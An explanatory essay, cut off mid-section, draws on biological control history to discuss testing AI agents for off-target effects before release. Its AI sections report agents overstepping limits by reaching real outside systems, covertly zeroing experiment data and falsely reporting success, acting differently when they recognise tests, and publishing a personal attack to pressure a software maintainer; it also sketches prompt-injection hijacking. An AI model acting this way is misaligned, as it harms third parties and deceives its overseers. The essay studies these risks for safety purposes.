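# Testing AI agents for off-target effects before release: lessons from biological control

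## Biological control, AI agents and the question of testing before release

Biological control is the use of a living organism to suppress a pest, usually an insect, a mite or a fungus that feeds on it. Because the organism may also feed on other species, many countries require tests before anyone releases it. AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by taking actions through software, raise a similar question. Before an agent works on live websites, accounts and networks, how can its developer find out what it will affect besides its task? Biologists have more than a century of releases to learn from, compared with a few years for developers of AI agents.

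### Classical biological control

*Biological Control of Weeds* (McFadyen, 1998) divides biological control into three techniques. People can protect the natural enemies a pest already has, or increase those enemies' numbers, for instance with repeated releases. They can also import a new enemy from abroad, expecting it to establish itself permanently without further releases. This last technique is called classical biological control. A biocontrol agent is an organism that people release to suppress a pest.

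A plant or insect that reaches a new continent usually arrives without the insects and diseases that keep its numbers down at home, and some of these arrivals multiply until they become pests. Classical biological control introduces one of these missing natural enemies to reduce the pest's numbers.

The campaign against the cassava mealybug in Africa is an example of this going well. Neuenschwander (2003), who took part in the campaign, describes it in *Biological Control of Cassava and Mango Mealybugs in Africa*. The Portuguese brought cassava, a South American shrub with starchy tubers, to Africa in the 16th century, and it became the main staple of about 200 million people there. Some 200 species of insects and their relatives live on cassava in South America, but it had few insect pests in Africa until the early 1970s, when the sap-sucking mealybug *Phenacoccus manihoti* arrived by accident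 in the Congo region. The mealybug spread through West Africa at about 300 km a year, and early tuber losses reached an estimated 80%. Insecticides did little because the mealybug shelters inside the leaves it deforms.

Finding an enemy took years. Collectors in northern South America first brought back insects from what they took to be the same mealybug, but those insects would not accept the African pest as a host. The mealybug they came from turned out to be a different species. In 1981 searchers finally came across the right one in Paraguay, and with it a small wasp, *Anagyrus lopezi*. The wasp is a parasitoid: an insect whose larva grows in or on a single host, feeds on it and kills it. (A parasite usually leaves its host alive, and a predator kills many prey over its life.)

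The wasp first went to quarantine in England, where researchers reared it and tested which hosts it would attack. Quarantine was also meant to stop the wasp's own parasitoids from travelling with it to Africa, where they might have held its numbers down. None ever turned up there. The wasps then went to the International Institute of Tropical Agriculture in Ibadan for breeding, with a permit from the Nigerian authorities, and the first releases followed before the end of 1981. Lema and Herren reported in 1985 on releases at four places in Nigeria. They found that the wasp was surviving and breeding without further help and spreading through the cassava-growing areas. In all, the institute and its partners bred more than 1.6 million wasps. Within about ten years the wasp lived wherever the mealybug did, from Senegal to South Africa.

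In most places mealybug numbers collapsed within two years, and later peaks were about a tenth as high as earlier ones. To test whether the wasp had caused the collapse, Neuenschwander's colleagues ran experiments that kept it out. In the experiments that did this with chemicals, mealybug populations grew to between 40 and 80 times those on plots where the wasp was active, which is strong evidence that the wasp was responsible. A later economic study put the return at between $200 and more than $500 for each dollar that donors had invested.

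Neuenschwander reports that the wasp did not attack native mealybugs. The evidence comes from field surveys of cassava and, in a sister project, of mango and other plants. It is good evidence about the mealybugs on those plants but weaker for species that live elsewhere.

The trials were a poor guide to how well the wasp would work. It did not at first look like a promising biocontrol agent in laboratory and field measurements. A close relative that the project released in 14 countries left no lasting population in any of them. In the sister project on mango, a computer model indicated that a second wasp should not be released, which proved wrong. McFadyen found that rules for picking the most effective biocontrol agent against weeds also had little or no predictive value, partly because success depends on climate and local enemies as much as on the insect. But she called the tests of what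 an insect will feed on well developed and reliable. So a programme may know fairly well what a biocontrol agent can eat but have little idea how numerous it will become.

### Weeds and insect pests

The mealybug is an insect, and its enemy was a parasitoid. Practitioners control weeds with plant-feeding insects or mites, or with fungi that cause disease in them. Since the mid-1800s, they have released more than 540 of these biocontrol agents against some 230 weed species in 97 countries.

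The two branches have very different histories of testing. An insect that eats weeds might also eat wheat, and quarantine laws exist largely to keep plant-eating insects out. McFadyen notes that laws against plant pests in the United States and Canada also came to govern weed control, which made its biocontrol agents "beneficial pests". Weed control has accepted the need for detailed tests of what else an insect would eat since the campaigns against prickly pear cactus. For parasitoids and predators, Australia began such tests only in the 1980s, and they were still not customary in many countries, including the United States, when McFadyen wrote. The cassava wasp, which spent time in an English quarantine laboratory, was tested more than most agents of this kind.

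It was still quick, with discovery, quarantine and first release all in 1981. In weed control, each biocontrol agent took an average of three years of a scientist's time to test and introduce, at a cost of about $460,000 in 1997. Dewar (2024), writing for CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, describes the work involved. Researchers look for the weed's enemies in its home range and check whether they also feed on its relatives there. They import the promising ones into quarantine, cage them with a series of other plants, and watch whether they feed, lay eggs and raise young. The cane toad, Australia's most notorious failure, went through none of these steps.

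The error rate of pre-release tests can only be measured from releases that were tested, and most of those are in weed control. Many releases of parasitoids and predators have no test result to compare with what happened afterward.

### AI agents and open environments

The AI agents discussed here are built on a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. On its own, such a model can't send an email or delete a file. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) count a system as an AI agent only if software connects the model to the world in a repeating cycle. The model plans a step, the software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as input for the next step.

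The software around the model is called the harness. It gives the model tools (such as a web browser or a command line), memory and permissions, and it can hold certain actions until a person approves them. Reid and colleagues use "harness" only for the part that runs the cycle and "scaffold" for the part that supplies tools and memory, but "harness" often covers both.

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to move a meeting to Thursday. The model outputs a request to read the calendar, and the harness fetches the entries. Thursday is full. The model may then suggest another day, or it may output an instruction to delete a Thursday entry that the user never mentioned. If the harness has permission to edit the calendar, it deletes the entry. The deletion depends on both the model's output and the harness's permissions.

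How closely people supervise AI agents varies by product. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. It included only products that could make at least three tool calls on their own and could change things on a computer as well as read them. Some chat assistants performed one set of actions and then waited for the user, while two agents that work in a web browser, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, gave the user no easy way to step in before the task was finished. Nearly all 30 ran on models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, so one model can run in many harnesses, with different tools and permissions in each.

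Where the AI agent works matters too. Inside a single company, one organisation controls every system the AI agent can reach. Reid and colleagues define an open environment as one with no central authority, where the AI agent acts through public infrastructure that its deployer doesn't control and deals with parties the deployer knows nothing about in advance. Their example is OpenClaw, a freely available framework whose AI agents have checked people in for flights and worked through customer-service systems on the open web. They are mainly concerned with AI agents that meet other AI agents, but their definition also fits an AI agent alone on a stranger's website. They add that such a setting has no perimeter to contain a failure.

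### What developers test before deployment

Before releasing a new model, a large developer runs tests called pre-deployment evaluations and usually publishes the results in a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, covers seven areas. Some concern malicious uses of the model, such as developing weapons or breaking into computers. One covers the model's general ability, and another covers its welfare. The two most directly relevant to off-target effects are agentic safety and alignment. For agentic safety, Anthropic tested whether the model would carry out harmful tasks as an AI agent, and whether text planted in a web page or file could hijack it. For alignment, it looked for harmful behaviour that nobody had requested, partly through automated audits and partly by monitoring the model's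 use inside the company.

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that in such tests an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, sometimes took reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goals. Anthropic released the model anyway, so a bad result in these tests does not by itself stop a release.

The AI agent that developers test can differ from the one they release. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic tested the model as an AI agent without the additional safeguards that it applies in production. Testing this way shows what the model itself is inclined to do, but may overstate the risk from the finished product. Tests can also understate the risk if a business later changes the harness, because giving the model new tools and wider permissions creates an AI agent that the model's developer never tested.

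Anthropic ran most of its evaluations in-house. Outside testers also take part, usually with a narrow brief. METR (2026), an independent evaluation organisation, examined Claude Mythos 5.2 under an unpaid agreement that covered only the model's ability to do AI research, not what it might do to third parties. METR worked through Anthropic's programming interface, with some further information from the company, and recorded its observations on 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the model's release.

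Anthropic publishes more than most. Staufer and colleagues looked at 30 products and found system cards specific to the AI agent, rather than the model inside it, for only four. For 25, they found no published results of internal safety tests. These figures measure disclosure, and some companies may well test without publishing. But when the researchers asked developers to correct the entries, only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

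### The question, and why the comparison needs an argument

The target of a biocontrol agent is the pest, and the target of an AI agent is its task and the systems it has authority to act on. Anything else either agent can reach is a non-target, such as a native moth, another company's server or a person unaware of the release. An off-target effect is harm that either agent causes to a non-target while pursuing its target.

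Nobody directs a biological control agent or an AI agent step by step after release, and both operate among far more non-targets than any laboratory can assemble. The people who decide on the release have only limited tests to go on. Both fields have had failures. Some organisms introduced for biological control attacked species that nobody wanted harmed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems, after the testers had told them they were in a simulation with no internet connection. How much can tests before release reveal about off-target effects afterwards?

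A method for testing biological control agents may not work for AI agents, even though the two problems have a similar structure. When a cage test works, it does so because of what insects can digest, which chemical signals they follow, and how slowly those traits change. Anyone who wants to borrow the method has to show that AI agents have properties that would make it work for them too.

At least three differences between biocontrol agents and AI agents will matter. Biocontrol agents must reproduce for a release to succeed, whereas an AI agent ordinarily runs because someone has started it. An AI model, unlike a caged insect, may also recognise a test and behave differently because of it, an ability that researchers call evaluation awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's own figures, which show that Claude Mythos 5.2 appeared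 to treat the situation as a test, and to let that shape a real choice, in 43% of its audit transcripts. Finally, developers often replace their models, whereas the wasp taken to Nigeria in 1981 never had a new version. On 9 November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the third version in five months.

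## Introduced species that attacked the wrong targets

Most biocontrol agents have caused no known harm to other species, but a few have done serious damage. At least four kinds of decision led to these failures. People released animals with very broad diets without testing them. They approved a weevil that tests had shown could live on close relatives of native plants, because few people valued the native plants at the time. They released a moth where it was safe, but it spread to places where it was not. Companies sold a ladybird without assessing its risks.

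*Nontarget Effects—The Achilles' Heel of Biological Control?* (Louda, Pemberton and colleagues, 2003) examines ten cases in detail, including several of those below. The researchers chose cases in which someone had measured the harm, so the ten cannot show how often harm occurs.

### Generalists that nobody tested

In the 19th century, landowners in the Caribbean imported the Javan mongoose to kill black rats. The mongoose eats many kinds of prey, and it also killed birds and reptiles.

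The cane toad is another generalist. The Conversation's *Everyone agreed cane toads would be a winner for Australia* recounts that Reg Mungomery, a Queensland government entomologist, brought toads from Hawaii to northern Queensland in 1935 and released them. He wanted them to eat the native beetles that were damaging sugar cane. According to iBiocontrol's *What is Weed Biocontrol?*, a guide for North American land managers, people already knew that the toad ate many other species, and nobody formally tested or approved it. The toad is also poisonous and kills native predators that try to eat it. A feeding test would have shown the toad's diet but would not have revealed this second harm.

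No one published a survey of the toad's effects on Australian wildlife for forty years, and it took even longer for anyone to study its effect on the beetles properly. Shine, Ward-Fear and Brown eventually examined sugar production in *A famous failure* and found no significant increase after the release. They suggest that the toads may have eaten some of the native animals that preyed on the beetles.

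Nobody had good evidence that the predatory snail *Euglandina rosea* would control giant African snails. In 1967, someone brought giant African snails to Tahiti to breed for food. They spread to neighbouring islands and ate crops and gardens. On Moorea, people once removed two wheelbarrow-loads from the walls of one house. The South Pacific Commission, a regional body, recommended *Euglandina*, which comes from Florida and Central America and eats other snails. It was introduced to Tahiti in 1974 and, with the approval of two agricultural agencies, to an orange plantation on Moorea on 16 March 1977.

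Clarke, Murray and Johnson knew of little evidence that *Euglandina* could control the giant snail (*The Extinction of Endemic Species by a Program of Biological Control*, 1984). There had also been a warning from Hawaii, where *Euglandina* had arrived in 1955. The earliest work they cite linking it and other introduced predators to the extinction of Hawaiian snails dates from 1969, eight years before the Moorea release.

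The non-targets on Moorea were seven species of *Partula*, small tree snails that lived nowhere else and had been studied by geneticists for decades. After the release in 1977, Clarke and his colleagues put four *Partula* in a plastic lunch box with one *Euglandina*, which ate them all within 24 hours. This was in effect a no-choice test, which offers an animal a non-target and nothing else, and anyone could have run it before the release.

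*Euglandina* spread across Moorea at about 1.2 km a year. In 1982 researchers searched valleys it had reached, including places where they had collected large samples of *Partula* in 1967 and 1980. They found only a few scattered survivors, all from one species and its hybrids, and predicted that nearly all the island's *Partula* would be gone by 1987. *The Extinction of Partula on Moorea* (Murray, Murray and colleagues, 1988) reported every species extinct in the wild, but later searches found a few remnant populations. *Deconstructing an infamous extinction crisis* (Haponski, Lee and Ó Foighil, 2019) put the loss on Moorea and Tahiti at 11 of 18 species.

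In *Negative impacts of invasive predators used as biological control agents*, Gerlach, Barker and colleagues (2020) examined whether *Euglandina* was the cause by comparing when it arrived with when the native snails declined on many islands. In the Society Islands, which include Tahiti and Moorea, they found no sign that *Partula* was declining until *Euglandina* arrived, and then the snails vanished within years. On Raiatea, the one species that survived lived too high up for *Euglandina* to settle permanently. They attribute the extinction of 30 tree snail species in the Society Islands to *Euglandina*. They found no good evidence that it controlled the giant African snail, whose numbers on Huahine, Raiatea and Tahaa fell before *Euglandina* arrived.

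Zoos kept some *Partula* alive in captivity. *500 snails mailed to Tahiti to reclaim their natural habitat* (Bassi, 2026) describes a shipment from the Detroit Zoo that was on its way to the island in September 2026, more than half a century after the first release of *Euglandina* there.

Entomologists knew that the parasitoid fly *Compsilura concinnata* attacked many species of caterpillar, and they thought this was an advantage. The US Department of Agriculture began releasing it in New England in 1906 to control two invasive tree pests, the gypsy moth and the browntail moth. The gypsy moth has one generation a year and the fly has three or four, so the later generations of flies have to grow up in caterpillars of other species. Entomologists expected native species to keep the fly's numbers high when gypsy moths were scarce, and to let it spread ahead of the moths.

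In 1915 the department started a 15-year programme that reared more than 300,000 wild caterpillars to see which parasitoids came out. The fly had attacked two-thirds of the 164 well-sampled species of larger moths and butterflies. Releases nevertheless continued until 1986, against 13 pests in all (Boettner, Elkinton and Boettner, 2000, *Effects of a biological control introduction on three nontarget native species*).

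Their experiments were on giant silk moths, which include the largest native moths in North America and which had become scarcer in the north-east. *The Effects of Compsilura concinnata, an Introduced Generalist Tachinid, on Non-Target Species*, by Elkinton and Boettner, describes the work in full. The researchers placed 500 newly hatched caterpillars of the cecropia moth on 100 black cherry trees in a Massachusetts forest, five to a tree. A cecropia caterpillar needs about 60 days to reach the pupal stage, but none of the 500 lived longer than 40 days.

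To find out what was killing the caterpillars, the researchers put out separate groups of 100 at each of the first three stages of growth, collected the survivors after about a week, and reared them indoors to see whether flies emerged. The fly killed 13% at the first stage, 27.5% at the second and 70% at the third. At those rates, about 19% of caterpillars would escape the fly at all three stages (0.87 × 0.725 × 0.30), and it would kill the other 81% or so before the fourth. An infection in the laboratory colony prevented the team from testing the last two stages.

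Five caterpillars on a tree might attract more flies than a natural population would. To check, Elkinton and Boettner put out caterpillars of another silk moth, the polyphemus, at one or five per tree on Cape Cod. The fly attacked a smaller share of the single caterpillars, but still a very high one. Elkinton and Boettner also collected 50 wild caterpillars of the threatened buck moth, with no artificial crowding, and the fly had parasitised 36% of them.

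It is harder to establish whether the fly caused the decline of silk moths. Nobody counted the moths before 1906, and the evidence that they were once common comes from collectors' descriptions. Elkinton and Boettner consider the fly the most likely cause, partly because the moths did not recover after DDT spraying ended in the 1960s. Louda and colleagues are more cautious. They point to habitat loss and other insecticides, and note that some silk moths have persisted alongside the fly for 95 years.

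*Parasitism of Native Luna Moths, Actias luna* (2003) reported that the fly attacked up to 62% of luna moth caterpillars at a given stage in central Virginia, yet silk moth populations there were robust. Wasps that attack the fly were common in Virginia, but Elkinton and Boettner had not seen them in Massachusetts. So the fly kills many native caterpillars, but its effect on a whole population may depend on which other species live there.

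The fly also did some good. Newswise's *Researchers document reason for invasive moths decline* reports that Elkinton, Boettner and a colleague linked it to the near disappearance of the browntail moth. The gypsy moth, however, has kept spreading.

Practitioners of biological control object when critics cite the toad and the mongoose as evidence against their field. iBiocontrol argues that these releases "had nothing to do with the discipline", which relies on rigorous testing to find natural enemies specific to one weed. The argument is fair for the mongoose, which private landowners brought in. It is weaker for the toad, because a government entomologist released it, and Shine and Phillips, in *Unwelcome and unpredictable*, count its importation among the failures of science. It does not apply to *Euglandina* or *Compsilura*, which official agencies approved or released as biological control.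 Still, nobody tested any of these animals for safety before release, so their failures are not evidence against such tests.

### Native thistles that counted for little

The weevil *Rhinocyllus conicus* did go through tests. It comes from Europe and Asia, and its larvae feed in the flower heads of thistles, where the seeds form. The United States released it in 1969 against musk thistle (*Carduus nutans*) and related rangeland weeds. North America also has more than 90 thistle species in another genus, *Cirsium*, many of them native and a few rare.

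Field records from Europe showed the weevil living on 7 of 9 *Carduus* species and 4 of 17 *Cirsium* species. In laboratory no-choice tests, adults fed on 12 of 16 European thistles. Researchers then caged weevils with four European thistles, two of them *Cirsium*, to see whether they could breed. The weevils laid eggs and their young grew to adulthood on all four. The researchers tested only one North American thistle. Adults sometimes ate its leaves, but the researchers did not test whether weevils could breed on it.

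The evaluators acknowledged that these results pointed to a risk for native *Cirsium*. They expected no major harm because the weevil generally preferred musk thistle, its larvae did worse on *Cirsium*, and the native thistles grew sparsely. Some ranchers regarded damage to native thistles as a bonus.

The weevil was reported on native thistles soon after its release. In California, researchers found it developing in 17 *Cirsium* species, three of them rare. Weevils from some of these plants were larger than those from *Carduus*, the opposite of what the European tests had suggested. By 2001, biologists had recorded the weevil on 22 North American *Cirsium* species.

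The best measurements come from sand prairie in Nebraska, which the weevil had reached by 1993. There were no musk thistles there, so its preference for them gave the native plants no protection. Ecologists had already shown by experiment that native insects in the flower heads of one native plant, Platte thistle, were limiting its seed production and its numbers. Few other cases have such good data from before the biocontrol agent arrived. By 1996 the weevil had reduced seed production by a further 85.9%, and the density of thistles in the study plots then fell sharply. Even so, the US Department of Agriculture let people move the weevil freely between states until August 2000.

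The ecologists Louda and Stiling had written of "unexpected levels of nontarget feeding" by this weevil and another. Hoddle (2004), in *The Strength of Biological Control in the Battle against Invasive Pests*, replies that the tests had led people to anticipate the attack, since both weevils fed and bred on a range of thistles. On this view, the tests worked, but how much society valued native plants changed between the 1960s and 2003.

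Suckling and Sforza (2014), in *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?*, largely agree. They rate the effect on Platte thistle as "major", the second-highest grade on their five-step scale. They also call it predictable and say that regulators would not permit the release today. The test list was also typical of its time. Hinz, Winston and Schwarzländer (2019), in *How Safe Is Weed Biological Control?*, found that between 1961 and 1990 testers usually tested relatives of the weed from its home region, and that plants native to the country of release became common on test lists only from about 1990.

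Hoddle is right that the tests gave good reason to expect attacks on native thistles, and Louda and colleagues themselves describe the attacks as consistent with the tests. But the tests did not predict how severe the damage would be. They measured which plants the weevil preferred, but not how it would behave in a prairie without its favourite thistle, or how much seed a native thistle could lose before its population declined.

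Changed values cannot fully explain the harm done by the second weevil, *Larinus planus*, because its evaluator misjudged the test results. The weevil reached North America by accident, and by 1990 researchers were testing it on crops and native thistles for possible release in Canada against Canada thistle, a European weed despite its name. It laid eggs on two of the native species, and its larvae developed there, though no adults emerged under the test conditions. The evaluator concluded that it was unlikely to form significant populations on native thistles. State and federal agencies then spread it through the western United States. In Colorado, researchers later found that it had destroyed 75% of the main seed-producing flower heads of Tracy's thistle, an uncommon native, while leaving nearby Canada thistle untouched. Tracy's thistle is a variety of one of the two species on which the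 weevil had laid eggs in the tests.

### A moth that spread beyond the place where it was safe

For decades, the cactus moth *Cactoblastis cactorum* was one of the great successes of biological control. Australia introduced it from Argentina in 1926 against prickly pears, cacti of the genus *Opuntia* that had become weeds, and it quickly brought them under control. Biologists knew that the moth could develop on nearly every prickly pear, and starvation tests showed that it might nibble other plants but could develop only on cacti. It was safe there because Australia has no native prickly pears. Louda and colleagues know of no non-target effects in any region without native *Opuntia*.

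In 1957 the moth was released on Nevis, a Caribbean island, this time to control a group of native prickly pears that people regarded as weeds. By 1960 at least one of the species had become less dense. Nobody considered beforehand, or studied afterwards, what the moth might do to cacti that people wanted to keep on Nevis or nearby islands.

The United States considered introducing the moth in the 1960s and decided against it. Mexico grows prickly pear commercially, and the plants also feed livestock and wildlife. The moth spread through the Caribbean, and in 1989 biologists discovered it in Florida. How it got there remains unclear.

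Five of Florida's six native prickly pears now host the moth. In one study of *Opuntia stricta*, the moth damaged up to 90% of the plants, and 15% of the plants under observation died. The same cactus is a weed in Australia, where the moth keeps it under control. The moth has also hindered efforts to restore a rare Florida cactus, *Opuntia spinosissima*. Suckling and Sforza rate the threat to that species as potentially "massive", the highest grade on their scale and one they give to no other case in their review. By 1999 the moth had reached southern Georgia. *Opuntia stricta* grows all around the Gulf of Mexico, so the moth could spread along it to the many native prickly pears of Mexico and the American south-west.

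Hoddle argues that the moth should not count as a biocontrol agent in North America because nobody released it there on purpose. This accurately describes the Florida case but omits the Caribbean release, which put the moth within reach of a continent full of its host plants. The tests had identified those hosts correctly, and a map of where they grew would have shown the danger. The authorities that approved the moth in one country had no control over where it went next.

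### A ladybird sold without a risk assessment

The Asian ladybird *Harmonia axyridis* eats aphids and scale insects, and growers wanted it as an alternative to insecticide. It was first used for biological control in western Europe in 1982, in France. *Harmonia axyridis in Europe* (Brown, Adriaens and colleagues, 2008) reports that companies sold it from 1995 in France, Belgium and the Netherlands.

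*Harmonia axyridis* spread beyond the places where customers released it. By 2008 biologists had recorded it for the first time in Spain, Sweden, Denmark, the Czech Republic and Italy, and it appeared to have established itself in the last three. *Harmonia axyridis in Europe* predicts that it will become one of the most widespread ladybirds on the continent. The beetle competes with native ladybirds for food and eats their young. The species most at risk are those that live on deciduous trees, feed mainly on aphids and have larvae that *Harmonia* can easily catch.

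van Lenteren, Babendreier and Bigler (2008) later carried out the kind of review that the ladybird had not had before it went on sale. Their assessment, *Harmonia axyridis*, covers its ability to establish itself, what it eats, how far it travels and where it goes. They found that it eats insects of several orders as well as animals that are not insects, may feed on plants, can travel more than 50 km a year and moves into non-target areas. An earlier comparison of 31 foreign natural enemies used in Europe had given it the second-highest risk score. They concluded that the existing information on its broad diet should have been enough to reject it, and that those who considered the release had apparently ignored it.

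The warning signs may seem more obvious in hindsight than they were at the time. But the main one was the ladybird's diet, which could be assessed without predicting how its numbers would grow. Reviewers who considered its diet and had the power to refuse its release would very probably have done so.

Government programmes have also skipped studies before release. When the Russian wheat aphid invaded the United States in 1986, officials distributed another foreign ladybird, the seven-spotted *Coccinella septempunctata*, without such studies so that they could respond quickly. The species had already been spreading since the 1970s. Over the same period, the once common nine-spotted ladybird became rare in the north-east, and extensive searches after 1985 found it only five times. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the seven-spotted ladybird displaced it.

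### The same four decisions with an AI agent

The toad mistake would be to give an AI agent broad tools and permissions on live systems without first testing what else it might alter. The thistle mistake would be to release an agent despite tests showing that it sometimes damages other people's systems, on the grounds that those people are not customers. The cactus moth mistake would be to approve an agent for one company's network, where it can do little harm, and then let it operate on the open internet under the same approval. The ladybird mistake would be to sell an agent without a risk review, although published reports already described the model inside it taking destructive actions.

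## What counts as an off-target effect

Few people would deny that the loss of Moorea's tree snails was an off-target effect of *Euglandina*. Milder cases are harder to judge. In Oregon, leaf beetles introduced as biocontrol agents temporarily became so numerous that they fed on roses and other ornamental plants in residential areas.

In *Using problem formulation for fit‐for‐purpose pre‐market environmental risk assessments*, Devos, Craig and colleagues (2019) define harm as an adverse effect on something of value. They want regulators to decide what counts as harm before anyone runs a test. A goal like "protect biodiversity" is too broad to test until somebody specifies which species or habitats matter, where, over what period, and how much damage is tolerable. The people who approved the thistle weevil in the 1960s placed little value on native thistles, so they hardly saw the weevil's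 attacks on them as harm.

In their review of weed biocontrol, Hinz and colleagues counted attacks in the field on native plants and on plants that people use, including crops and garden ornamentals. They left out attacks that affected only other invasive weeds closely related to the target. They included attacks whether or not they did lasting harm. Seeing an insect feed is fairly easy, but showing that a plant population has declined can take years of counts.

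### Collateral damage, spillover and sustained attack

The review sorts attacks mainly by whether they can persist. Collateral damage occurs when a biocontrol agent feeds on unrelated plants, typically within 50 metres of the target weed, after an outbreak has used up the weed. The agent cannot develop on these plants, so the feeding ends within days or a couple of weeks. The attack on the Oregon roses is an example. Testers rarely try plants this distantly related to the weed, so they rarely predict this kind of attack.

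Spillover also happens near the weed, where the biocontrol agent is numerous, but it affects plants in the weed's own family. The insect can at least partly develop on these plants, but it cannot sustain a population on them without the weed. Canada released the weevil *Mogulones crucifer* in 1997 to control houndstongue, a European weed, and the weevil also attacked a native relative, *Hackelia micrantha*. Researchers monitored the native plant for three years, both among houndstongue and away from it, and found that the attacks did not persist where there was no houndstongue. A population model indicated that the weevil would cause houndstongue, but not the native plant, to decline.

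In a sustained attack, the insect completes its development on the non-target plant and maintains a population there whether or not the weed is present. The thistle weevil did this on Platte thistle in Nebraska, where there was no musk thistle. Sustained attack is the kind most likely to reduce a whole species.

Hinz and colleagues know of no case in which spillover reduced a non-target population, but they add that few studies have looked. They also had to judge which attacks were sustained. If an insect had colonised isolated stands of a non-target, they took this as a sign of sustained attack. They also assumed that attacks were sustained if tests before release had shown that the insect could live on several related plants. So they labelled some attacks as sustained based on test results, without direct evidence that the insect persisted in the field.

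One insect can cause all three kinds of attack. In 1995 Australia released the sap-sucking bug *Aconophora compressa* to control lantana, an invasive shrub from tropical America. The bug caused collateral damage that nobody had predicted, and it spilled over onto plants that existing evidence had suggested it might attack. It also kept up a sustained attack on fiddlewood, an ornamental tree in lantana's family that proved a very good host but that testers had never offered it. The damage to fiddlewood and other plants worried the public. When researchers later surveyed the bug's home range, they found it on plants from several families. A more thorough survey before release might have revealed this broad diet.

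"Spillover" therefore describes what an insect does to a particular plant in a particular place. Calling *Aconophora* a spillover species would hide its more serious attack.

### Harm that passes through another species

All of these are direct attacks, in which the biocontrol agent itself feeds on a non-target species. An insect that eats only its target can still harm other species by changing what they eat or where they live.

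Tamarisk is a Eurasian shrub that has taken over many riverbanks in the American south-west. In 2001 the US Department of Agriculture began releasing a leaf beetle, *Diorhabda*, that strips its foliage. But the southwestern willow flycatcher, an endangered songbird, nests in tamarisk where native willows have gone. The beetles don't attack the bird, but if they strip the shrubs in the middle of breeding season, its nests lose their shade and cover. The department at first kept releases far from the bird's nesting areas, but by 2008 beetles from a later release in southern Utah had reached some of them. The department ended its release programme in 2010.

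Gall flies caused a different kind of indirect effect. Practitioners released two European species of *Urophora* in North America to control knapweed. The larvae spend the winter inside the weed's seed heads, where deer mice eat them. In 2006 the ecologists Dean Pearson and Ragan Callaway reported that mice carrying antibodies to a hantavirus, which can kill people, were more than three times as abundant where the flies provided this food. They later found that the mice also ate the seeds of native plants, which reduced the number of seedlings.

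Host tests could not have shown either effect, because they record only what the insect does to a plant. Someone would have had to ask which animals use tamarisk and which might eat the flies. Devos and colleagues recommend writing out such chains of events in advance as "pathways to harm", in which every step must happen for the harm to occur. If good evidence shows that one step is very unlikely, the assessor can dismiss that pathway without studying its other steps.

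The gall flies' abundant larvae fed mice, which led to more mice and therefore more infected mice. The flies were a health risk partly because they controlled knapweed poorly. If they had controlled it well, they would have destroyed most of their own habitat, leaving few larvae for the mice to eat.

### The definition applied to AI agents

Harm caused by an AI agent also counts as an off-target effect only if the victim is outside the target and the agent is still pursuing that target. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case. A volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used software library, rejected code submitted by an AI agent running on OpenClaw. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision. It was still trying to get its code accepted, but it harmed a person it had no authority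 to act against.

Failing at the task is a different problem from an off-target effect. If an AI agent books a flight to the wrong city, the user loses money, but the harm stays within the task. The same is true of some deliberate failures. In one of Lynch and colleagues' simulations, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment at an AI company, secretly replaced the experiment's key data with zeros, and then reported that it had run successfully. The model interfered covertly in 11 of 20 runs of that scenario. This is worse than a booking error, but it is sabotage of the assigned work, so a test for it has to check that work.

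Misuse is harm that the user asks for. In another simulation, the founder of a failing company had GPT-5.5 send 11 investors a payout figure that his lawyer had not approved. He then had it remove from the accounts a $35,000 payment to himself. He meant to deceive the investors, so they were part of the target. Similarly, the native prickly pears that the cactus moth damaged on Nevis were the plants it was introduced to control.

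Hijacking happens when an attacker plants instructions in something the AI agent reads. A web page might contain hidden text telling the agent to forward the user's email, and the agent might treat this as a request from the user. If it does, the attacker has replaced the agent's target. Biological control offers little guidance here because an insect has no instructions to replace.

A victim may suffer just as much from misuse or hijacking as from an off-target effect, and developers need to test for all three. A test for misuse needs a malicious request, a test for hijacking needs planted text, and a test for off-target effects needs an ordinary request and something nearby that the AI agent could damage.

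The definition also depends on who grants authority. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) treats an AI agent's departure from a rule as relative to whoever holds the rule, who may be the user, the developer or the owner of a system the agent touches. These people can disagree. A user can authorise an AI agent to collect data from a website, but not to bypass the website's access controls. Technical access is also different from permission. An AI agent can use a password it finds in a public file, but the account still belongs to someone else.

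An AI agent can also have indirect effects while acting only on its target, as the beetle did while eating only tamarisk. Suppose a company asks an agent to delete an old spreadsheet, and it deletes only that file. If another department's billing software still reads the spreadsheet, customers stop receiving bills.

### Harm compared with what?

In the flycatcher case, whether the beetle did harm also depends on the baseline, the state against which someone measures the change. The beetle removed nesting habitat if the baseline is the riverbanks just before its release, but it removed an invader if the baseline is the riverbanks before tamarisk arrived.

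AI researchers met this problem well before today's AI agents existed. In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues included side effects in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They imagined a robot that earns a reward for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase on the way, because nothing in its reward mentions vases. A designer cannot list everything the robot should leave alone. Researchers therefore looked for a general penalty on changing the world, so that the robot would maximise

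*R* − *β* × *d*(*s*, *b*)

where *R* is the reward for the task, *s* is the present state of the world, *b* is the baseline, *d* measures how far apart they are, and *β* sets the weight of the penalty.

If the baseline is the state of the world when the robot started, the robot is penalized for every change, including changes other people make. In a sushi restaurant, it would have a reason to stop customers from eating.

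Another baseline is the world as it would have been if the robot had never acted. With this baseline, the customers can eat, but the robot may gain by undoing its own good work. Suppose it earns a reward for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before the vase falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the robot, so once the robot has its reward, it can reduce the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

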